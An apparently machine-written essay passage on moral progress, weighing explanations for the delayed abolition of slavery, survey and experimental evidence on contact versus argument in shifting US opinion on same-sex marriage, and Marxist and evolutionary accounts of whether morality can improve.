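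The argument had serious weaknesses. It did not challenge the premise that any natural inferiors could rightly be enslaved. Jorati also objects that its users accepted insulting stereotypes too quickly, and that these concessions gave people a reason for delay. Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia physician who opposed slavery, thought that slaves who had become unfit for freedom should remain slaves "for the good of society". William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, wrote in 1807 that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of freedom, as the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* reports. Even Jones, in a 1799 petition, did not ask for everyone to be freed immediately, although he may have been speaking strategically. Reflectors who reasoned this way could have agreed that slavery was wrong and still kept it going for another generation.

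### Honour

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah compared the end of Atlantic slavery with the end of duelling in Britain and of foot-binding in China. People widely agreed that all three practices were wrong long before any effective movement against them, according to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, which draws on an interview with him. Appiah thinks that a change in what counted as honourable ended them. He told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code, and that a person with a sense of honour cares about being entitled to that respect.

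The Church had long condemned duelling when the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought the Earl of Winchilsea in 1829. Within three decades such a duel would have been unthinkable, as The Independent's *The Honour Code* observes. A gentleman duelled to defend his standing, which included being above the ordinary law, so telling him that duelling was sinful or illegal did little good. But duelling and foot-binding were both elite practices, and The New York Times (2010) summarises Appiah as saying that they lost their prestige once they began to spread to the lower classes.

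In China, too, people had long known that foot-binding was cruel and unhealthy. Appiah emphasises the reformer Kang Youwei, who began campaigning against it in the late nineteenth century and worried about how it made China look abroad. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues instead that foot-binding was a convention no family could drop alone, because its daughters would then have trouble finding husbands. On this account, it collapsed when parents joined associations and pledged to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet. The reformers' organisation then deserves more of the credit, though shame at foreign opinion may have made parents willing to join.

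Slavery fits Appiah's theory of honour less well. A duellist gained honour by duelling and could lose it when the code changed, whereas most Britons owned no slaves. Hamilton College's *Appiah Addresses Changing Codes of Honor in Levitt Lecture* reports his answer that British workers could not take pride in their labour while slavery associated labour with inferiority. That may help to explain the mass petitions of the 1830s, but it does much less to explain the small committee of 1787. Carnegie Council also objects that Appiah's honour often becomes a mere quest for reputation, which is a problem if he wants it to support morality reliably. If European visitors had admired bound feet, concern for China's reputation would have been a reason for binding them.

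### A world without slaves

The philosopher Nigel Pleasants agrees that moral argument was not enough, but for a different reason. He holds that people stayed complicit in slavery because they could not conceive of doing without it, not because they didn't know it was wrong. If an institution seems as unavoidable as illness, people can think it dreadful without believing that anyone ought to abolish it.

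Bernard Williams described the classical Greeks similarly in *Shame and Necessity*. According to Philobiblon's *A moral test*, he thought they generally did not try to justify slavery, but believed their society needed it, hoped they and their relatives would never be enslaved, and otherwise ignored the problem.

Pleasants's *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery* (2018) argues that both biomedical approaches to moral enhancement, such as drugs, and traditional ones misunderstand how an individual's psychology relates to problems that the structure of society creates. The same worry applies to idealized reflection if it improves the thinker without changing what he believes is possible.

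The explanation works better for Athens than for Britain. France had almost no slaves at home in Bodin's day, and the British voter of 1750 lived among wage labourers, so both men could easily picture a society without slavery. They might have found it harder to picture a profitable sugar island without it, but Wesley was willing to give up the sugar. An alternative for the colonies may still have mattered a great deal to people less devout than Wesley.

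### Would more time and information have helped?

The delay has four possible explanations. Critics may have lacked a premise they needed. People with something to lose may have resisted good arguments. Perhaps nobody could conceive of a workable alternative. Or people may have agreed that slavery was wrong without being moved to act. All four could be true of different people, and they have different implications for reflection.

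Missing premises seem to explain only a small part of the delay. The Germantown settlers argued from the golden rule, which every Christian accepted, but some readers did not apply it to Africans. More information would have helped readers who had false beliefs about Africans, but not those who, like the imaginary clerk, gave no weight to Africans' suffering.

More time and information could make motivated resistance worse. A planter with another ten years to think might only find better excuses. Defenders of slavery argued variously that the captives had been spared in a just war, that they were naturally inferior, and that they were not yet ready for freedom. The anonymous author of "Letters of a Negro" (1788), who described himself as a former slave, accused masters of deliberately producing vices in their slaves to justify their own power. If he was right, planters had themselves created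 the evidence they saw first-hand. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* also suggests that interests mattered, arguing that economic change helped groups with little stake in slavery to mobilise against it.

Sincere people have this problem too. Nielsen discusses Zell Kravinsky, a businessman who gave a kidney to a stranger in 2003. A donor's risk of death was about 1 in 4,000, and Kravinsky reasoned that refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. Nielsen has not donated, although he admits he has no good argument against it. He takes medicine that can be hard on the kidneys, but he suspects this reason is partly a rationalization, and he finds it hard to tell whether his fear led to the argument or the argument led to his fear. More facts about kidneys might not help him much. Yudkowsky's condition that people be more as they wish they were would help more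 than knowing more or thinking faster, but only if the person wishes to be free of the bias.

If the arguments failed because people could not imagine an alternative to slavery, information about institutions not yet invented would help a lot. An AI that knew how later economies worked could show an Athenian that a rich city can do without slaves. A philosopher with unlimited time but only the knowledge of his own century would have to invent such an economy himself.

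Lack of motivation is the explanation most favourable to recovery, because the people concerned had already reached the right conclusion. Thomas Jefferson wrote that a slave who stole from his master might be as justified as a man who killed in self-defence, yet he owned slaves until he died. He and others may have lacked a vivid awareness of what slavery involved. According to Clarkson, the abolitionists' diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed 454 people packed into the hold, horrified people at once. Brown says that the campaign made visible what everybody knew but did not want to think about. Brandt's vivid confrontation with the facts would have done the same for someone reflecting alone.

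But mild disapproval may not be enough for CEV, which considers how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. If most Britons in 1750 mildly disapproved of slavery and the planters strongly wanted to keep it, a procedure that left those feelings unchanged could favor the planters.

### Preparing the ground

An argument can matter without triggering the change it recommends. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, which is sceptical of philosophers' influence, notes that Jeremy Bentham wrote essays against criminalising sodomy but did not publish them in his lifetime. A commenter replies that ideas still affect what people choose within the limits set by economic conditions, and that a philosopher can help bring about change at the right moment.

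This is plausible for some of the early critics of slavery. Quakers had no hierarchy enforcing a theological orthodoxy, so dissenters such as Lay had an unusual chance of persuading the others. Benezet then carried the case to a wider public. In 1785, Clarkson entered a Cambridge essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will, and he took much of his material from one of Benezet's books. He entered to win a prize but came away committed to abolition. By contrast, the Germantown petition can have had little influence while it was forgotten, and no comparable line of influence runs from Gregory to the London committee.

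These cases are also selected with hindsight. In 1808 Clarkson published a map that showed the forerunners of abolition, including Lay and Benezet, as streams flowing into one river. He drew it after Parliament had banned the slave trade, when he knew the campaign had succeeded. Anyone who searches the past for early supporters of a cause that won will probably find some, and will pay less attention to equally confident critics whose causes lost.

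In the same homily in which he condemned slavery, Gregory also condemned usury and argued that people who dig for gold overstep the limits of what God has given them. Few people today regard him as a pioneer on either of those subjects. Other early moral arguments remain unsettled. Ancient Buddhist texts condemn eating meat, for example, and most people still eat it. Gregory's homily shows that a fourth-century Christian could reason from his starting values to rejecting slavery. Judging whether such people usually would have done so, given more time, requires considering everyone else who thought carefully about slavery, and many of them, including Augustine, accepted it.

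## Did contact or argument change minds about same-sex marriage?

Researchers measured American opinion on same-sex marriage while it was changing, and some interviewed the same people several times over the years. This allows a much more direct comparison between argument and personal contact, which at first sight is a non-rational cause, than is possible for the slave trade. Nobody polled Britons about the slave trade, so historians have to infer what changed their minds from petitions, pamphlets and votes.

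The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running national survey of American adults, first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared the answers with hundreds of other attitudes in the same survey. The average attitude moved by 0.34 percentage points a year, while support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76. But from 2006 to 2018, the survey had accidentally left out the word "should", asking whether same-sex couples have the right to marry instead of whether they should have it. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) used only the correct wording and found that support rose from 11.8% in 1988 to 67.5% in 2022, or 1.67 points a year.

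Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows a similar rise in support, from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023. Support fell to 65% by May 2026. Most of the decline was among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Support among Democrats stayed at 87%.

### Generational replacement

Support can rise without anyone changing their mind, because older opponents die and younger supporters reach adulthood. To separate this replacement from real changes of mind, researchers follow people born in the same years from one survey to the next. If those born in the 1940s give different answers at 60 than they gave at 40, replacement cannot be the reason. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) uses this method to divide the change in attitudes to same-sex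 relationships into replacement and changes of mind.

Figures in Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in support came from generational replacement. Support rose from 33% in 2003 to 49% in 2013. Over the same period, Millennials, born since 1980, grew from 9% of adults to 27%, and their support rose from 51% to 70%. These figures imply that support among everyone older rose from about 31% to 41%. If the mix of generations had changed but their views had not, support would have reached only 37%, so replacement would account for about 4 of the 16 points. But most Millennials came of age after 2003 and may never have held any other view as adults. Counting their whole rise as replacement brings the figure to about 9 points. Deaths among the oldest Americans explain a little of the rest, but many people clearly changed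 their minds. Among those born between 1928 and 1945, support rose from 17% to 31%.

From 1973 to about 1990, every generation in the GSS became more hostile to gay sex as it aged. Around 1992, generations with average ages of about 60, 40 and 20 all started becoming less hostile. Rosenfeld infers from this that something happened to the whole country at once.

### What each explanation predicts

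If contact changed minds about same-sex marriage, people's attitudes should shift after they learn that someone they know is gay, and people who never learn this should lag behind. If argument changed minds, attitudes should shift after people hear good reasons, no matter who gives them. If law and social norms changed minds, attitudes should shift after court rulings, even among people who have made no gay friends and heard no new reasons.

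Rosenfeld adds the influence of political leaders. The share of Americans who said that gay sex was always wrong fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. In between, Bill Clinton campaigned for president on a promise to let gay people serve in the military, and he included them in his description of a common America when he accepted his party's nomination. No major-party nominee had done anything like this before. Rosenfeld admits that the timing proves nothing, but neither contact nor argument easily explains such a sudden drop.

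### Evidence for contact

In Pew Research Center's 2013 survey of 1,501 people, 14% said they had changed their minds and now supported same-sex marriage. Of these, 32% said it was because they knew someone gay, 25% said they had thought about it more or simply grown older, 18% said the world had changed and the shift was inevitable, and 18% said people should be free to do what makes them happy without government interference. These percentages are based on only about 200 answers, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Having a gay friend is easier to remember than a gradual change in what one's neighbours think.

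Rosenfeld reports that the share of Americans who knew they had a gay friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67% in 2008. The AIDS crisis had led many gay people to come out, partly because they needed to organise politically. But people with gay friends might support gay rights for reasons other than that contact. Gregory Lewis points out in *Personal Relationships and Support for Gay Rights* that gay people are more likely to come out to those who already seem sympathetic.

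DellaPosta (2018), in *Gay Acquaintanceship and Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, tried to address this problem using a group of people whom the GSS interviewed in 2006, 2008 and 2010. He matched those who had a gay or lesbian acquaintance with people who had none but were otherwise similar, including in their initial views on same-sex marriage. Those with an acquaintance were more likely to become supportive later. Penn State's *People With Gay and Lesbian Acquaintances Tend to Support Same-sex Marriage* reports that, before matching, support rose from 45% to 61% among people with a gay acquaintance and fell from 22% to 18% among the rest. (The question lacked the word "should" in all three years, but this affected both groups.) Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. For example, people with gay acquaintances may live in cities where opinion was about to change anyway.

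*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) followed 1,378 Americans through interviews in 2008, 2014 and 2016. It compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so that fixed traits such as upbringing could not distort the result. People who gained a gay friend or relative between interviews became over 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. The effect remained in a model that allowed for attitudes to influence friendships as well.

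Contact had a larger net effect than anything else Lee and Mutz measured, yet it explains little of the national change in those years. The share of people with a gay friend or relative rose only from 64% to 71%. If each additional person with such a tie became 20 percentage points more likely to support marriage rights, national support would rise by about one and a half points, but it rose by 13. Contact, declining religious commitment and rising education together account for only about 30% of the increase.

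Contact may have had most of its effect earlier, or may work slowly. Half of Americans had a gay friend or acquaintance by about 1995, and half supported same-sex marriage by about 2012. Rosenfeld suggests that contact took time to influence people's views. But a 17-year lag might also appear if contact mattered little and something else drove both trends.

Contact does not affect everyone the same way either. *My Friend is Gay, But…* finds that people with a gay friend generally have more positive attitudes to gay people, but that this does not hold for evangelical Christians.

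### Arguments in public

The effect of argument is harder to measure, because nearly every American heard some argument about same-sex marriage and surveys seldom recorded who heard what. Lee and Mutz found that people who gained more education became more supportive. They may have learned to weigh reasons better, but they may also have met more gay people or picked up their classmates' opinions.

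Americans have argued publicly about abortion for decades, yet average opinion has barely moved. In 1972, 48.9% thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion, compared with 43.9% in 2016. So a long public debate does not reliably change the average view. But the arguments for same-sex marriage may have been better, or its opponents may have had less to say in reply.

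The amount of campaigning does not explain why support for same-sex marriage grew, because opponents had more money to spend on repeating their message. In the early 1990s the main groups opposing gay rights had more than ten times the income of the main groups supporting them, and in 2010 they still had about three times as much.

### Courts and norms

In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the United States. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the ruling. Respondents' own opinions did not change, but immediately after the ruling they thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, this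 increase in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in actual support over the previous 15 years.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* also describes an experiment that Tankard and Paluck ran before the ruling. Some participants read an invented expert opinion that the Court would very probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read that it very probably would not. The first group expressed more personal support for same-sex marriage. The real ruling had no such effect, perhaps because an opinion given just after reading a news item is less stable than one measured over several months.

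State laws may have done more. Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues (2019) studied about a million people who took bias tests on a public website over 12 years. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast in a state after it legalised same-sex marriage. In the 15 states that never did so, bias rose just after the Supreme Court's decision. Hehman accepts that causation may run both ways, since states tend to legalise same-sex marriage when opinion is already shifting. Lee and Mutz found no additional shift in states that had recently legalised it, but their sample, though more representative, was far smaller and could have missed a modest effect. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, finds that news of the ruling also made Israelis more hostile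 to homosexuality.

The recent fall in support among Republicans doesn't fit any of these explanations well. Same-sex marriage stayed legal, Republicans are very unlikely to have lost a third of their gay friends in four years, and no important new argument seems to have appeared. Gallup notes that support fell as conservative leaders attacked diversity programmes. Some of the fall may reflect changes in who identifies as Republican. But if leaders can lower support this quickly, they could also have helped to raise it, as Rosenfeld thinks Clinton did.

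### The canvassing experiments

The best way to compare contact with argument would be to assign people to each at random. In December 2014 *Science* published what appeared to be such an experiment. Michael LaCour, a doctoral student, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, reported that canvassers had talked to voters in Los Angeles about same-sex marriage for about 20 minutes. Gay and straight canvassers both seemed to change minds at first, but only the gay canvassers' effect seemed to last. If this had been true, it would have been strong evidence that contact with a gay person has a lasting effect that the same message from a straight canvasser does not.

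David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, admired the study and began a pilot for a follow-up in May 2015. Far fewer people responded than LaCour had reported, so they called the survey company they believed had done his fieldwork. The company had never heard of the project. In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) then showed that the data looked artificial. LaCour had supposedly recruited voters in one county, but their first ratings of gay people, on a scale from 0 to 100, matched those in a 2012 national survey almost exactly. Answers to such questions tend to cluster at numbers like 50. In the later rounds this clustering disappeared, and the changes followed a perfect bell curve, as if someone had taken the national survey and added random noise.

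*Science* retracted the paper later that month. McNutt (2015) writes in the notice, *Editorial retraction*, that the journal did so because LaCour had misrepresented the payments to participants and the study's funding. She adds that he had not produced the original data. Green agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not.

Broockman and Kalla published their own experiment in 2016, on attitudes toward transgender people rather than same-sex marriage. Canvassers talked to voters for about ten minutes about the difficulties transgender people face, and encouraged them to think about times when others had judged them for being different. Three months later, these voters were more accepting than voters who had talked to a canvasser about recycling. The experiment confirmed that a short conversation can have a lasting effect. It did not confirm the most striking claim in LaCour and Green's retracted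 study, that the canvasser's identity mattered, because canvassers who were not transgender succeeded too. An earlier article included in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* is therefore only partly right to suggest that the experiment confirmed the retracted result.

Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) comes closer to testing argument by itself. It reports three experiments on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, and again none concerned marriage. In the immigration experiment, some canvassers gave voters only arguments. Others gave the same arguments, exchanged personal stories with the voters and listened without judging them. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, while the conversations with stories reduced hostility for at least four months. The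 reduction was about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

This is good evidence that arguments from a stranger on the doorstep do little to change minds, but reasons may still have played a part in the conversations that worked. Someone who feels the canvasser has listened to him may be less defensive and consider the same arguments more fairly. A story can also contain information, such as how deporting one member affects a family.

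### Contact as evidence

Contact can also give people a reason to change their minds. An American in 1990 might oppose same-sex marriage because he thinks gay men are incapable of lasting relationships, then learn that a colleague he has liked for years has lived with the same man all that time. That relationship is a counterexample to his belief, so it would be odd to put his change of mind in the same category as imitation.

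False beliefs of this kind seem to have mattered. *The effect of the promiscuity stereotype on opposition to gay rights* cites earlier work by Pinsof and Haselton, who found that thinking of gay people as promiscuous was associated with opposition to same-sex marriage, particularly among sexually conservative people. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who thought same-sex marriage would undermine the traditional family fell from 56% in 2003 to 46% in 2013. The share who thought same-sex couples could be equally good parents rose from 54% to 64%.

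Opponents also predicted that same-sex marriage would lead fewer men and women to marry each other. Dinno and Whitney (2013), in *Same Sex Marriage and the Perceived Assault on Opposite Sex Marriage*, found no significant effect on marriage rates between 1989 and 2009, although few states had allowed same-sex marriage by then. After the highest court in Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage, campaigners introduced state legislators to married same-sex couples from their own districts. Some of the legislators had never talked to anyone they knew to be gay. Opponents failed to overturn the decision, even with the support of the governor and the Catholic Church. Rosenfeld thinks the couples' ordinary family lives discredited the predictions of disaster.

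Some details of DellaPosta's results fit this account. Close friends had no more effect than acquaintances, which would be surprising if contact worked mainly through affection. The effect was larger among people who were unlikely to have a gay acquaintance, who presumably had the most to learn. Contact also seems to reduce prejudice against gay people more than prejudice against racial minorities. A common explanation is that people often get to know someone before they learn that he is gay, so they have already judged his character without the stereotype.

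Knowing one gay man in a lasting relationship is enough to refute the belief that no gay man has one, but it is weak evidence about how most gay people live. A careful person would learn more about that from a good survey. People who change their whole view because of one likeable colleague may be reaching the right conclusion by a poor inference. Contact also affects people without giving them evidence, by making contempt awkward to express and giving them a personal reason to want the law changed.

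Contact also does not refute a religious objection. In 2013, 56% of Americans said same-sex marriage went against their religious beliefs. Someone who believes God forbids it can discover that his gay neighbours are devoted parents without having to give up that belief. This may be why contact made so little difference to evangelicals.

### Could reflection have replaced contact?

If an AI had extrapolated the volition of an American who opposed same-sex marriage in 1988 because of false beliefs about gay people, Yudkowsky's condition that he "knew more" would have removed the basis for his opposition. Good statistics would have done this more reliably than a chance friendship. Much of what researchers call contact was also a gain in knowledge. Many of the Americans who reported no gay friends in 1985 must have had some without knowing it, so they lacked a fact about people they already liked.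 Contact could not have worked this way for a British voter in 1750, who had no enslaved friends.

Many opponents also held principles from which reflection could have started. Even in 2013, a third of those who opposed same-sex marriage said that same-sex couples should have the same legal rights as other couples. Some may have preferred civil unions without contradicting themselves. Others probably had conflicts among their views, which the search for reflective equilibrium is meant to expose.

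For a religious opponent, the result would depend on whether reflection changed his religion or his reading of scripture. Lee and Mutz found that people who stopped calling themselves born-again Christians became more than twice as likely to support same-sex marriage, but it is unclear whether better information would have led them to stop. An opponent who gave no weight to gay people's happiness would be like the clerk who gave none to the suffering of Africans. More facts would not change his mind, though a friendship might. None of the surveys shows how many opponents were like this.

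The failure of doorstep arguments is weak evidence of what unhurried, well-informed people would conclude on reflection, since they would have more than ten minutes and no stranger to resist. It is a bigger problem for simpler substitutes for reflection. An AI that only predicted how actual voters would respond to a list of arguments might find that hardly any of them changed their minds, and wrongly conclude that their views were stable.

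The starting values also depend on when someone measures them. Republican support for same-sex marriage was 55% in 2022 and 37% in 2026, so a procedure that began with Republican opinion would have had a different starting point in each year. If those starting points led to different answers, the result would depend partly on which politicians people had been listening to.

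## If morality follows the economy, can it still improve?

Political leaders may change public opinion on one issue within a few years. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels thought the economy had a much deeper influence, because it determines which moral ideas a whole society finds natural. Engels also thought morality had improved over time, and it is not obvious how both claims could be true.

### Historical materialism

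Marx summarised the theory now called historical materialism in the short preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). A society's productive forces are what it uses to make things, including its machines and its workers' skills. Its relations of production are, roughly, who controls those forces, such as who owns the land and whether the people working it are slaves, serfs or employees. A "superstructure" of law and politics rests on these relations, and people's ways of thinking correspond to them. At first the relations help the productive forces to grow. Later they become "fetters", a period of revolution begins, and the superstructure eventually changes too. People fight out the conflict in legal, religious or philosophical terms, but Marx thought those terms did not explain it, just as a man's opinion of himself is a poor guide to what he is.

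Marx and Engels argued in *The German Ideology*, written in the 1840s, that the class that controls material production also controls the production of ideas. In his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, Marx also claimed that mankind only sets itself problems it can solve, since a problem arises only when the means of solving it exist or are forming. Gregory of Nyssa is an awkward case for this claim, because he condemned slavery some fourteen centuries before anyone abolished it on a large scale. But Marx could reply that one bishop's objection doesn't show that mankind had set itself the problem, and that Gregory's homily had no effect because the conditions for abolition were missing.

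Engels applied the theory to morality in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), an attack on the philosopher Eugen Dühring, who believed that moral principles were as timeless as mathematics. Engels's example is the commandment not to steal. Every society with private ownership of movable property needed it, but in a society where nobody had a motive to steal, people would laugh at a preacher who proclaimed it.

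He explained the demand for equal rights in a similar way. Long-distance trade needed owners who could exchange goods under the same laws, and manufacturers needed workers who were free to make contracts. Guild rules and noble privileges blocked both, so merchants and manufacturers demanded equality, in terms too general to apply only to themselves. Yet Engels noted that the American constitution recognised the rights of man while confirming slavery. Workers then applied their employers' principle to their own situation and demanded social and economic equality as well. Their demand rests partly on an argument from consistency, which people could also discover by reflection.

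### Functional explanation

On this theory, moral ideas arise from an economy and also help to keep it going. That seems to explain the ideas by their effects, although an effect cannot come before its cause. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to solve this problem by arguing that historical materialism relies on functional explanations. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. This doesn't put an effect before its cause, because it was already true before birds had hollow bones that such bones would make flying easier for them. Similarly, respect for contracts might spread in a trading town because the town was already a place where such respect would help trade.

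Jon Elster, another philosopher sympathetic to Marx, objected that this leaves out the mechanism. G. A. Cohen replied that people could reasonably believe the explanation about birds before Darwin discovered how it worked. But for moral beliefs the mechanism matters a great deal. Rulers might promote convenient ideas, or towns of honest merchants might outcompete the rest. Or people might hear many arguments and accept the ones that make sense of their working lives. The economy would then affect which arguments succeeded, but people would still believe the conclusions for reasons. Cohen gave reason a large role. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes his view that if a socialist revolution is inevitable, it is because of what people, "being rational, are bound to do".

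If each economy produces the morality that suits it, the voter of 1750 had the morality of a trading empire and his descendant had that of an industrial one. Each believed his own was better. Engels wrote that no one would doubt that morality, like other branches of knowledge, had "on the whole" progressed. He thought the workers' morality was the best available because it represented the future and had the most elements likely to last. But a morality might also last because rulers had become better at preventing revolts.

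Engels suggested a more promising comparison earlier in the same chapter. Under Boyle's law, a gas's volume varies inversely with its pressure. The chemist Henri Regnault found that the law fails for gases close to turning liquid, but it was not an error, since it still holds approximately within limits. Moral rules might likewise be right for the conditions that produced them, and progress might consist of finding out where they stop applying. Engels did not take the comparison that far, and doing so might have committed him to saying that slavery was right in a slave economy.

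### Was ancient slavery just?

The philosopher Allen Wood (1972) began a long dispute by arguing that Marx did not consider even capitalism unjust. Pleasants's *Did Marx really think that capitalism is unjust?* explains that, for Wood, standards of justice belong to a mode of production, and an institution is just if it suits the mode of production it is part of. So ancient slavery was just, but slavery under capitalism is unjust. Wage labour under capitalism is just, because the worker sells a week's labour power for what it is worth on the market. Wood thought Marx still condemned capitalism, but as one might condemn a disease, because servitude and misery are bad for people. On this reading, Marx is committed to denying that one economy can be more just than another, though people's lives can improve from one to the next.

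Pleasants objects that hardly anyone thinks slavery was wrong because it fit badly with capitalism. Slavery still fit capitalism well when Britain abolished it, so by Wood's test the abolitionists destroyed a just institution. The test also gives no clear answer about farming animals, since capitalism could probably do equally well with or without it. Pleasants defends the weaker claim that an economy supplies the concepts people use to argue about justice, but not the conclusions they reach. This is much easier to believe, and it allows people within one economy to argue each other out of mistakes.

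Vanessa Wills argues in *Marx's Ethical Vision* (2024) that Marx had a moral standard throughout his life. Zheng (2025), in *Does Socialism Need Morality?*, summarises this standard as whether something helps or hinders the development of human nature. Wills identifies human nature with labour in a broad sense. People act deliberately on the world to meet their needs, and so acquire new abilities and needs. The goal is a society of "rich individuals", whose abilities develop in many directions. Wills (2011), in *Marx and Morality*, also includes in this goal people's rational control over their surroundings and their society. The right action depends on what is possible at the time, so trying to establish communism too early would be wrong because it would probably set the cause back.

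By this standard, a later morality is better if people who live by it can develop more fully, whatever caused them to adopt it. Slavery plainly harms the development of slaves, but its long-run effects make it harder for the standard to condemn. Engels argued elsewhere in *Anti-Dühring* that without ancient slavery there would have been no Greek science and eventually no modern socialism. If Atlantic slavery sped up industrialisation, as Heblich, Redding and Voth found, someone who added up human development over centuries might excuse it. Wills's defenders would have to say that a less brutal route was available, or that nobody may develop humanity at the slaves' expense. The second reply adds a principle of fairness that the standard does not obviously contain.

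Wills also thinks that morality would disappear under full communism, because things would already be as they ought to be. Ng (2026), in a review of *Marx's Ethical Vision*, replies that people would still lie and betray their friends, and that to want anything is to think that something should be different. Ben-Meir (2024), in another review, expects new technologies to keep raising moral dilemmas. Ng thinks that only morality as obedience to an external law would disappear, and that an ethics of human flourishing would remain. If so, Wills can explain progress because she has one standard that does not change with the economy. A sceptic can still ask where that standard came from. Many-sided individuality was a popular ideal among German writers in Marx's youth, and Engels would have wanted an economic explanation for that.

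### Learning from crises

In *Progress and Regression*, the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to avoid fixing a goal for progress by defining it in terms of how a change happens. In her account, societies meet crises that their practices cannot handle, and they make progress when they learn from the experience and regress when they shut it out. With same-sex marriage, people came to see marriage as more than a means of having children and gave up rigid gender roles. Economic change can cause a crisis without determining whether a society learns from it.

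Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, doubts that anyone can identify learning without a standard of what is true or good. Supporters of strict immigration limits also say they have learned from experience. Jaeggi and Fuerstein both disagree with them, but Fuerstein admits that he does so because he thinks their moral and factual views are wrong. A Jamaican planter who responded to the revolt in Saint-Domingue by watching his slaves more closely could also have said he had learned from experience.

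Fuerstein prefers a view he takes from the American philosopher John Dewey, that progress is an improvement in people's reflective, well-informed satisfaction with their society. In the twentieth century, urban growth and new kinds of work gave women more opportunities, which made the old restrictions more frustrating. Women then developed arguments against the restrictions, and many people came to endorse the resulting changes. In his account, economic change can prompt moral change, but the moral change counts as progress only if it improves this kind of satisfaction.

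Fuerstein's test of progress must count everyone's experience equally, or a planter's satisfaction could outweigh his slaves' misery. Fuerstein openly assumes equality and accepts that his view will therefore tend to rank Western societies above others on matters such as women's rights. But Engels traced the modern demand for equality to the needs of trade, and someone who rejects equality because of that origin will not accept Fuerstein's test either.

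### Injustice as a cause

Peter Railton and Joshua Cohen connect the cause of a moral change to its justification more directly. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton defines a person's real interests as what a fully informed version of that person would want for their actual self. Lonnie, a traveller in Railton's example, feels ill and wants milk. He is dehydrated, and if he knew this he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. For Railton, one social arrangement is morally better than another, roughly, if it does more for everyone's real interests, counted impartially. When a society discounts a group's interests, that group tends to become discontented, which creates pressure to take more account of those interests.

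Joshua Cohen (not G. A. Cohen) applied a similar idea to slavery in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). Slavery was unjust because it violated slaves' interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Those same violations led slaves to work slowly, run away and rebel, so owners had to spend heavily on force. Slave societies were also vulnerable in war, since their enemies could recruit the slaves. And some people condemned slavery because they recognised that it was unjust. So slavery's injustice helped to end it, even where people gave it up only out of self-interest.

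This is a good answer to the claim that economic causes and moral progress exclude each other. An economy includes the people it harms, and their responses to the harm help change it. One objection is that slaves' frustrated interests are enough to explain their resistance, so calling slavery unjust adds nothing to the explanation. Joshua Cohen can reply that we still learn something when we find that the features that made slavery wrong also made it less stable. The more serious problem is that this tendency toward instability can be weak, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

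People's requests also don't always reveal which of their interests are frustrated. According to Engels, when Prussia abolished serfdom after its defeats in 1806 and 1807, peasants petitioned the king to let them stay in servitude, because otherwise nobody would look after them in hard times. On Railton's account, they probably had a real interest in security, but their preference for serfdom was mistaken or forced. An observer who relied on the petition would have concluded that serfdom suited them.

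### Values as adaptations

The evolutionary version of the theory doesn't rely on class conflict and usually doesn't claim that morality progresses. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that values depend on how a society captures energy. Foragers tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept steep hierarchies and forced labour, and people in fossil-fuel societies favour equality and dislike violence. Morris thinks that societies did better when their values suited their source of energy, so each age tends to get the ideas it needs. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard asked in reply whether values could still help societies in this way if everyone knew that this was their only purpose. People who oppose slavery usually do so because they think it is wrong, rather than because they think opposing it is efficient.

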